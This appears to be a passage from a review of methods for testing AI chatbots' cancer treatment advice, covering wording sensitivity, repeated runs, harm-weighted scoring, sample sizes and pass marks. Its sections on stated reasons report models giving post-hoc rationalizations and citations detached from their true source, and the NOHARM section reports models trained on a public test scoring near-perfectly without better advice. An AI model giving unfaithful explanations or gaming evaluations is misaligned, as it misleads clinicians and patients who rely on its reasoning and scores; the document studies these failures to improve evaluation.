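These percentages are hard to compare because the studies counted different things. For example, if an answer makes ten claims and cites one page that supports one of them, 100% of its sources support a claim, but only 10% of its claims have support.

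### Right treatments with wrong reasons

*Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was among the first studies to grade a medical model's reasons separately from its answers. GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that could read images, answered 207 multiple-choice questions from a medical journal's picture quiz. It got 81.6% right, compared with 77.8% for physicians who could not look anything up. But 35.5% of its correct answers came with a flawed explanation, so it gave both a correct answer and a sound explanation on only about 53% of the questions. Most of the flaws were misreadings of the image.

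That model is long out of date, but a recent study of breast cancer found the same problem. In *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Almeida, Borges and colleagues, 2026), an oncologist checked every claim in ten treatment plans. Gemini 3.5 Flash had produced them with the help of search tools, several assistant programs and a separate fact-checking step. The oncologist still found 75 errors:

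| Error | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrong or missing recommendation | 27 |
| Right recommendation, wrong or incomplete reason | 22 |
| Real source, but wrong claims about it | 12 |
| Overconfident or outdated claim | 12 |
| Invented source | 2 |

Nearly a third of the 75 errors were faulty reasons for good advice. Misused sources were six times as common as invented ones, and checking whether the references exist would have caught only two of the errors.

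Only one oncologist reviewed the ten plans, so the exact proportions are uncertain. Almeida and colleagues also don't say how many claims the plans contained, so the share of wrong claims is unknown. The review took an average of 1 hour and 35 minutes per plan, which few doctors could spare.

*Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedR-Bench, a benchmark built from published case reports, 496 of which concern treatment. A program based on GPT-4o splits a model's reasoning into steps, discards those that only repeat something, and searches the web to check the rest. It also counts how many of the steps in the original report the model included.

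For most of the five models, more than 95% of treatment reasoning steps were factually correct, but the best model's treatment plans scored only 30.65%.

One likely explanation is that the program checks each step on its own, so a true statement that doesn't apply to the patient, like the one about bevacizumab, would pass. The models also typically left out between a fifth and a third of the important steps in the original reports. The plan scores may be too harsh, since doctors often publish a case because it was unusual, and a conventional plan might then count as wrong.

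### Why a stated reason may not be the real one

A chatbot writes the explanation for its advice the same way it writes everything else, by picking words that fit the question and the text so far. A written explanation that comes after the recommendation can't have led to it. One that comes first can affect the recommendation, but the question alone may already have made a particular treatment almost certain. A model trained on many texts that mention "stage III colon cancer" alongside "surgery" and "chemotherapy" will probably recommend both, even if the explanation before them is bad or missing.

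The picture quiz results fit this account. Jin and colleagues told GPT-4V to describe the image before it answered, and in 27.2% of its correct answers the description was flawed. Those answers can't have depended much on the parts it got wrong. In the study by Bolla and colleagues, models chose the same exam answer in most runs but supported it with largely different key facts. *Knowledge Elicitation with Large Language Models for Interpretable Cancer Stage Identification* (2025) warns that the reasoning a model gives for a cancer's stage can be a "post-hoc rationalization", a justification produced after the fact.

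Citations, too, may not show where a statement came from. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* describes a study in which van Dort and Heuss examined the internal workings of a model that answers from retrieved documents. They found that the model's decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. When Ekenci and Altan asked ChatGPT for references after each answer, it may have looked for sources that fitted what it had already written.

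A true explanation is still useful because a doctor can check it against the patient's records, but it is less useful for predicting what the chatbot will recommend to someone else. Suppose a chatbot says it chose three months of CAPOX over six months of FOLFOX because the patient is a violinist and could lose feeling in the fingers. One could test this by asking the question several times with and without mentioning the violin. If the chatbot chooses three months of CAPOX just as often without it, the violin probably had little effect on the choice.

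### Which errors could change a decision

Some errors in the details are harmless. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, a study of orthopaedic guidelines, 37% of 2,736 references had the wrong PubMed ID number and 27% had the wrong page numbers, but only 7% were invented. Just 28 of the 350 answers had perfect references, so a grader who required perfection would fail 92% of them. Many would fail for errors that no patient would notice, although wrong ID or page numbers do make a claim harder to check.

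It is more useful to ask whether correcting the error could change a patient's or doctor's choice. The dose example in this table is invented. Zhao and colleagues found the staging error in an answer from a small Llama model, and the other examples come from the 2024 answers that Ekenci and Altan graded.

| Detail | Error | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Stage III pancreatic cancer described as having spread to distant organs | A patient gives up on treatment that might have cured them |
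| Expected benefit | Radiotherapy for testicular cancer described as useful more often than guidelines say | A patient expects treatment he doesn't need |
| Eligibility | Reasons for caution about testosterone replacement presented as absolute bans | A patient goes without treatment he could have had |
| Risk | Rare complications of a testicular implant presented as routine | A patient turns down the implant |
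| Dose | A misplaced decimal point | A patient receives ten times too much of a drug |

The same Llama model also mislabeled Abraxane, a chemotherapy drug, as a targeted therapy. This error is less likely to change a decision, but it might lead a patient to expect milder side effects.

The harm an error does also depends on the reader. A hospital doctor would normally look up the dose in a treatment protocol and might never use the chatbot's figure. A patient could panic if the hospital's form showed a different dose from the chatbot's.

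So how many errors are harmless? Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, tested an AI system on 469 questions about the records of patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Its answers differed from the experts' consensus, at least in part, on 115. A senior haematologist reviewed these and judged that in 50 of them the system's answer was either defensible or better than the experts'. Another 57 were errors, of which 33 were clinically significant and 24 were not. (The remaining eight were partly correct or technical failures.)

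Only 29% of the apparent mistakes were clinically significant errors, so critics who say that strict grading exaggerates the problem are partly right. But the system's real errors were more serious than the experts' disagreements. The oncologists who answered the same questions disagreed with one another 64 times, about as often as the system made errors, but only 12 of those disagreements were clinically significant.

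An automatic grader can be built to make similar distinctions. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) describes one for colorectal cancer that compares the recommended drugs with the correct ones, first by exact name and then by class. A model that recommends capecitabine instead of fluorouracil, a closely related drug, fails the comparison by name but passes the one by class. The score by name is twice the number of matching drugs, divided by the total number of drugs in the two lists. To count as correct, an answer must score at least 0.67 by name, have the right intent and contain no drug flagged as unsafe for the patient.

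By this formula, the invented answer that added bevacizumab to FOLFOX would score 2 × 1 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.667 and narrowly fail if FOLFOX counts as one item. If FOLFOX counts as its three separate drugs, the answer would score 2 × 3 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.86 and pass, unless someone had flagged bevacizumab as unsafe for this patient.

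## What a test across several prompt templates should require

To measure the effect of wording, a researcher needs several versions of a question that differ only in wording. The NCCN template in the 2023 ChatGPT study and the three requests in NPC-RubricBench changed the task as well as the wording. Good rewordings are hard to write because a tiny change can reverse a medical fact. For example, software that compares texts by overall similarity scores "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" as almost the same.

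### Rewordings that keep the meaning

In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) built a set of 2,000 checked rewordings by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite 200 multiple-choice medical questions in ten ways each. The model spelled out abbreviations, swapped clinical terms for everyday ones, reordered sentences and reframed the question, among other changes. They told it not to change negation, timing, the side of the body, severity, stage, drugs, doses or numbers.

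The team then checked the versions in three ways:

1. Three programs estimated whether the original implied the new version and whether the new version implied the original. Both directions matter. "Stage III colon cancer" implies "colon cancer" but not the reverse, so a version that lost the stage should fail. A version passed if at least two programs put the probability at 85% or more in both directions, and 1,776 did.
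2. GPT-5.2 and a medical model judged whether any diagnosis, drug, symptom or finding had changed. They rejected 23 versions.
3. A clinician reviewed the 1,776 versions without seeing the models' verdicts, then looked again at the 23 rejections and restored eight. That left 1,761.

Nobody reviewed the 224 versions that failed the first check. Some may have been faithful but unusual rewordings, and excluding them could make the test easier than real conversations. For a test of cancer treatment advice, it would be safer to have two oncologists review every version that passed and a sample of those that failed.

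Alkaeed and colleagues define two useful measures. *Sensitivity* is the share of rewordings that change the model's answer. *Worst-case instability* compares the model's best and worst results on one question, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

sensitivity = changed answers ÷ number of rewordings

worst-case instability = best result − worst result, over the original and all its rewordings

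If two of ten rewordings change the answer, the sensitivity is 0.2, whether or not the original answer was right. The worst-case instability is 1 if the original answer was right and at least one of the new answers is wrong. It is 0 if the original answer and both new answers are wrong.

The two measures can give quite different results for the same model. On the harder of two question sets, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer for 12% of rewordings, but it answered 26% of the questions right with some wordings and wrong with others.

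A model can score well on worst-case instability by always being wrong. Qwen2.5-1.5B had the lowest instability on the harder set, at 15%, but got only 29% of the original questions right. Qwen3-8B-Biomedical had the highest, at 37%, but got 72% right. It was therefore right under every wording for at least 35% of the questions (72 − 37), compared with at most 29% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. A test should report the share of questions a model gets right under every wording, as well as its instability.

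All 16 models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and they only had to choose a letter, so the figures don't show how often a leading chatbot would change a cancer treatment plan. The checking method and the measures should work for ordinary chatbots too, but a test of those must also measure how much the answers vary when the same prompt is repeated. This study had no such variation because the team always took the model's most probable letter.

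### What the reporting guidelines ask for

Two published checklists apply to studies of this kind. *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) presents the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART), developed with help from 531 clinicians, researchers, editors, patients and others. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) covers medical uses of language models more broadly. Shan Chen and Danielle Bitterman, who worked on the 2023 ChatGPT study, co-wrote TRIPOD-LLM.

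| Part of the test | CHART | TRIPOD-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Wordings | Print the prompts, and say who wrote them and how | Describe how the team designed and chose the prompts |
| Repeats | Describe any check of reproducibility | Describe prompt work, including consistency of outputs, and settings such as temperature |
| Types of error | Describe how answers differ from the reference, and any check for harmful ones | Include measures of accuracy, consistency and errors |
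| Worst result per patient | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| Raters | Say whether they knew which chatbot they were grading | Give their qualifications, instructions and agreement |
| Human comparison | Nothing specific | Say how performance compared with that of humans and other models |
| Sample size | Say how the team chose it | Give the number of patients or records |
| Pass marks | Provide the study protocol | Report results on measures chosen beforehand |
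| Updates | Give the model's version and the dates of the queries | Report results after any update |

CHART sets rules for reporting a study, not for designing one. A team that asks each question once, in one wording, with raters who know which chatbot they are grading, can satisfy CHART by reporting those choices. *Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram*, a completed form for one study, lists 450 responses and zero repeat queries. The case for requiring several wordings, repeats and the other parts therefore has to come from the evidence.

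Even following the reporting rules would be an improvement. Huo and colleagues found 137 studies of chatbot health advice from before CHART, and fewer than 40% reported basic details such as the date of the queries or the number of chat sessions. None of the eight studies reviewed in *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* printed its prompts in full, and only one cited a reporting guideline for language models.

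### Wordings from real users

A test should take its wordings from the people who will use the tool, since researchers may choose changes that are too easy. Alkaeed and colleagues found that expanding abbreviations or switching between active and passive voice had relatively little effect. Reframing the question and replacing clinical terms with everyday language were among the most disruptive changes, and patients often do both.

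Real users also leave things out, so a realistic test needs vague requests too, even though the best answer to them may be different. The team should decide in advance what ought to stay the same under each template. Here is how that might look for the invented patient with stage III colon cancer:

| Template | What a good answer does |
|---|---|
| A doctor's summary in clinical terms | Gives the full plan |
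| The same facts in a patient's everyday words | Gives the same plan in simpler language |
| The same facts with typing errors | Gives the same plan |
| The same facts from a frightened patient | Keeps the stage, risks and trial results the same, but may discuss the options differently |
| The same facts, followed by "What should happen next?" | Gives the correct next step, perhaps without the full plan |
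| "How do you treat colon cancer?" | Asks about the stage, or explains how treatment depends on it |

Only the first three templates can measure the effect of wording alone. The others test whether the model responds sensibly to fear, vagueness and missing facts.

Another kind of variation adds facts that shouldn't affect the advice. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a safety benchmark from real questions that general doctors had sent to specialists. For each of 100 cases, specialists picked ten of 20 possible changes, such as an addition to the patient's medical history, that would leave their recommendations the same. Every model did worse on the altered cases, but performance dropped less for tools that searched medical sources before answering than for general chatbots.

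The team should test the product that people will use. The NOHARM researchers typed about a tenth of the benchmark into several medical AI products by hand. Wherever they could compare, the products scored lower than the same systems did through a programming interface. But the tests ran in different months, so updates may explain part of the gap.

Most of the test cases should also stay private. The NOHARM team published 30% of its cases and kept the rest private. It then gave one model the published answers and trained another on them. Both scored almost perfectly on the published cases but not on the private ones, so a developer could pass a fully public test without improving its model's advice.

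### Repeats of every prompt

Each prompt needs several runs, each in a new chat session, to separate the wording effect from run-to-run variation.

Five answers to each of two wordings give 20 pairs of answers to the same wording and 25 pairs to different wordings. The wording effect is the difference in how often the two kinds of pair agree. If 80% of the same-wording pairs agree and 72% of the different-wording pairs do, the effect is 8 points, although the underlying change in the model's answers can be much larger.

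Repeats also help find rare mistakes. If a model makes a certain error in 10% of its answers, the error has a 41% chance of appearing at least once in five answers and a 96% chance in 30 answers (five for each of six templates).

The team should send the prompts in random order over a few days. If it finished one template before starting the next, an unannounced model update in between could look like an effect of the wording.

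Some researchers repeat only part of a test to save money. In *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of harmful omissions in medical answers, the scores for 18 scenarios are averages of five answers, but the other 42 scenarios have one answer per model. This is a reasonable way to estimate an average across scenarios, but it doesn't show whether a bad score on one of the 42 was typical or a fluke.

### Separate scores for each kind of mistake

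A test should give each answer at least four separate scores, for the main recommendation, the supporting details, omissions and sources, because a good score on one doesn't guarantee a good score on the others. GPT-4, for example, sometimes recommended a strategy that matched the Hamburg board's but added irrelevant suggestions.

The reference answers should list every acceptable treatment, or the test will count harmless switching, such as between CAPOX and FOLFOX, as an error. *Clinical evaluation of large language model recommendations in melanoma* (Babic, Umihanic and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with a tumour board in Bosnia and Herzegovina, and 82 of the 151 patients had more than one treatment option. The team also gave the models the guidelines from the year of each patient's diagnosis. Without these, a model could lose marks for recommending a treatment that became standard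 only after the board had met.

### Weighting by possible harm

The NOHARM study offers a way to separate serious errors from trivial ones. Three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible actions from 1 to 9. A 9 means leaving the action out could cause severe harm, and a 1 means taking it could. Ratings of 2 and 8 mean moderate harm, 3 and 7 mean mild harm, and 4 to 6 are for actions that are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. An action counted as severe only if all three physicians agreed.

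One case concerned a 68-year-old woman with metastatic melanoma who wanted to continue the immunotherapy drug nivolumab after a severe reaction to it. GPT-5.5 gave a safe answer, recommending that the next dose be cancelled and that she be referred urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer was also fluent and detailed, but it was unsafe because it recommended giving the dose with extra medication and a slower infusion, despite the risk of a worse reaction.

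The researchers gave mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a good plan has seven actions: one that could cause severe harm if omitted, two that could cause moderate harm and four that could cause mild harm. An answer that omits only the action in the severe category includes six of the seven, or 86%, but with the weights it gets 20 (2 × 8 + 4 × 1) of 44 possible points, or 45%.

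Wu and colleagues chose the weights because the ranking of the models stayed stable when they varied the weights a little. The weights do not measure how much worse one harm is than another. Researchers testing cancer advice could use weights that patients and oncologists had agreed on, and they should report the number of severe errors separately so that readers don't have to accept the weights.

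Depending on the system, advice in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases could have caused severe harm, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it, so some of these omissions might not have misled a doctor. Oncology was not one of the ten specialties, so the rates may be quite different for cancer.

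### The worst result for each patient

An average error rate doesn't show how errors are distributed among patients. Imagine two models that each make 30 severe errors in 1,500 answers about 50 patients, a rate of 2%. The first makes one error for each of 30 patients, while the second makes all 30 about the same patient. Asking again would usually expose the first model's errors. The second model gives the same dangerous advice under every wording, so its developers need to find out what it gets wrong about that kind of patient.

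Alongside the average, the testing team should publish the number of patients who received at least one severe error and the number who received one with every template. It can also report the results for the worst template, since a patient who writes in that style doesn't benefit from better results on the others.

The more answers a model gives, the worse its worst answer is likely to be. If every answer has an independent 2% chance of a severe error, 18% of patients will have at least one severe error across ten answers, and 45% will across thirty. Comparisons of models' worst results should therefore use the same number of wordings and repeats for each model.

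### Blinded raters and a human comparison

Raters who know which model wrote an answer may favour the model they expect to be better. In the melanoma study, four oncologists graded the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and three of the four worked outside the hospital whose decisions served as the standard. A test of wording should also hide from raters which template produced each answer. This requires some editing, because an answer that opens with comfort reveals that the question came from a frightened patient.

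The test should also measure how consistently each rater scores. An easy way is to include some answers twice without telling the raters. If a rater gives the two copies different scores, part of the apparent effect of wording comes from the grading.

An AI judge can grade most of the answers if experts check it first. The NOHARM grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another (kappa 0.80 versus 0.78). The experts should check the judge separately on each template, because a judge that misgrades answers written in everyday language would make wording seem to affect the advice when it doesn't.

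The test should have doctors answer some of the same questions, including the reworded ones. Colourful language lowered doctors' scores too in the follow-up study by Gourabathina and colleagues, so it may be unreasonable to expect perfect stability from a model.

If doctors will use the tool, the test should also measure what they do with its advice, because a model's own score is a poor guide to how good the final plan will be. In a randomised NOHARM study, 101 general physicians each wrote plans for six cases, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved their plans, but they often left out good suggestions that GPT-5.4 had made, and their plans still scored lower than those of many AI systems working alone.

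### How many patients a test needs

Take a test with 50 cases, six templates and five repeats, which gives 1,500 answers. Suppose none contains a severe error. The true rate could still be above zero, and the highest rate that fits the result at the usual 95% level is

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*,

where *n* is the number of independent observations. If all 1,500 answers are independent, the limit is about 0.2%. That sounds reassuring, but thirty answers about the same patient are not thirty independent tests. A model that understands the case will probably do well every time, and the sample may simply not include the kind of patient it gets wrong. If only the cases are independent, *n* is 50 and the limit is about 6%.

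The truth usually lies between these extremes. Statisticians describe how alike the results within a case are with the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The effective number of observations is

*n* = total answers ÷ (1 + (answers per case − 1) × correlation).

Wu and colleagues report correlations of 0.5 to 0.85 for their cases. These describe overall results on altered versions of a case, not severe errors in cancer advice, but they give a rough idea:

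| Correlation within a case | Effective number of answers | Upper limit on severe errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 97 | 3% |
| 0.85 | 58 | 5% |
| 1 | 50 | 6% |

Once the correlation is high, more repeats hardly help, but more patients still do. A team needs about 300 cases without a severe error to bring the cautious limit down to 1%, and a single error would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

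The team could cover all 300 patients without running the full set of prompts on each one. It could use all six templates and five repeats for 50 cases, to measure the effects of wording and repetition, and then ask about 250 more patients once each, rotating the templates. That makes 1,750 answers, only 17% more than the 1,500 from the first 50 cases. Preparing the reference answers would take more work than running the extra queries. At the 46.5 minutes per patient that oncologists needed in *CancerGUIDE*, 250 more cases would take one oncologist about 194 hours.

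### Pass marks fixed beforehand

A team that chooses its pass mark after seeing the results can make almost any tool pass. ChatGPT-4o's success rate in the urological tumour board study was 98% or 56%, depending on the definition of success.

The right marks depend on the use. A hospital that wants a second opinion for its tumour board might require, before testing, that:

- the tool beats a program that always gives the most common recommendation
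- the upper limit on severe errors is below 1%
- no meaning-preserving template scores more than five points below the best one
- at least 90% of patients get an acceptable main recommendation under every such template

These numbers are invented, and a chatbot that advises patients directly would probably need stricter ones because no specialist checks its answers. Writing the numbers down early makes it easier to spot test plans that can't meet them. For example, a test with 50 patients can't meet the 1% requirement even if every answer is perfect.

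### Retesting after each update

A pass applies only to the version the team tested. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* describes its results as outputs from a defined period, not as permanent rankings.

Compressing a model so that it needs less memory can change how stable its answers are, even though users never see the change. Alkaeed and colleagues tested some models at full precision and in compressed form. On the easier question set, compression raised the worst-case instability of Llama 3.1 8B from 12% to 20%. Most of the changes were smaller, and one model became 7 points more stable on the harder set, so nobody could have predicted the result without running the test.

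Instructions that help one system can harm another. In the NOHARM study, a prompt that asked for complete recommendations improved the general chatbots but made the specialised medical tools worse. In the liver cancer study by Masthoff and colleagues, the long prompt helped older GPT models with staging and liver scores but apparently did not help GPT-5.4. A hospital that changes its model should therefore retest its standard prompt.

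A full retest after every model update may be too much. A sensible compromise is to rerun a fixed set of cases each time, add some new ones, and repeat the whole test if the results change by more than an agreed amount. Testers should also retest the model when new treatment guidelines come out, even if the model is the same, because the right answers may have changed.

### Is sensitivity to wording partly a scoring error?

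*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that rigid scoring has exaggerated the effect of wording. They tested seven models on six general benchmarks with 12 templates each. Some common scoring methods look for an answer in an exact format or compare the probabilities of the option letters. These methods can mark a right answer wrong when a template leads the model to phrase it differently.

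The scoring method sometimes made a large difference. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another AI judged the meaning of the answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

This criticism could apply to Alkaeed and colleagues, who also compared the probabilities of option letters. But they probably avoided much of the problem by keeping the answer options and the required format the same and rewording only the medical question. The criticism applies more to Liao and colleagues, who counted differences in layout as inconsistency in breast cancer advice.

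Individual answers can change with the template even when the average score is stable. Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers to 300 questions. For 73% of them, a model was either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. For the other 80, it was right under some templates and wrong under others. On a set of very hard science questions, that happened 48% of the time. The models always chose the most probable next word, so sampling can't explain much of this variation.

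The objection is a good reason to grade answers by meaning, but tests should still use several wordings because a patient depends on the answer to one question, not on the model's average.

### Cost, and the option of a fixed form

Grading 1,500 answers takes much more work than generating them. At ten minutes per answer, three oncologists who each graded every answer would need 250 hours apiece. Instead, an AI judge could grade all the answers, and oncologists could review every answer it flags for a severe error, plus a random sample of the rest. If they found no severe errors in a sample of 300 unflagged answers, the share of all unflagged answers with severe errors would probably be below 1%. The sample should cover many different patients.

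Hospitals could share these costs, since most will consider the same few models. Each would still need a smaller local test, because available treatments and the way doctors write records differ from hospital to hospital.

A hospital could also avoid much of the wording problem by having users fill in a form instead of writing the question. The form could ask for the stage, biopsy result, fitness and earlier treatment, and a program could put the answers into one tested prompt. The form could also block submission if the stage was missing. Konzmann and colleagues report that structured prompts tended to do better than free descriptions of a case. In one breast cancer study, GPT-4o agreed with the board in up to 93.9% of cases when given structured prompts and the hospital's own protocols. The comparison between structured prompts and free descriptions is mostly across different studies, so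 the prompts may not explain all of the difference.

With a fixed form, the test would need fewer templates but just as many patients and repeats. It would also have to include forms with mistakes, because a standard prompt would present errors like those in the Hamburg referral forms in the same format as the correct facts. A hospital's form also wouldn't help patients who ask an ordinary chatbot at home, since they choose their own words and may not know their stage.
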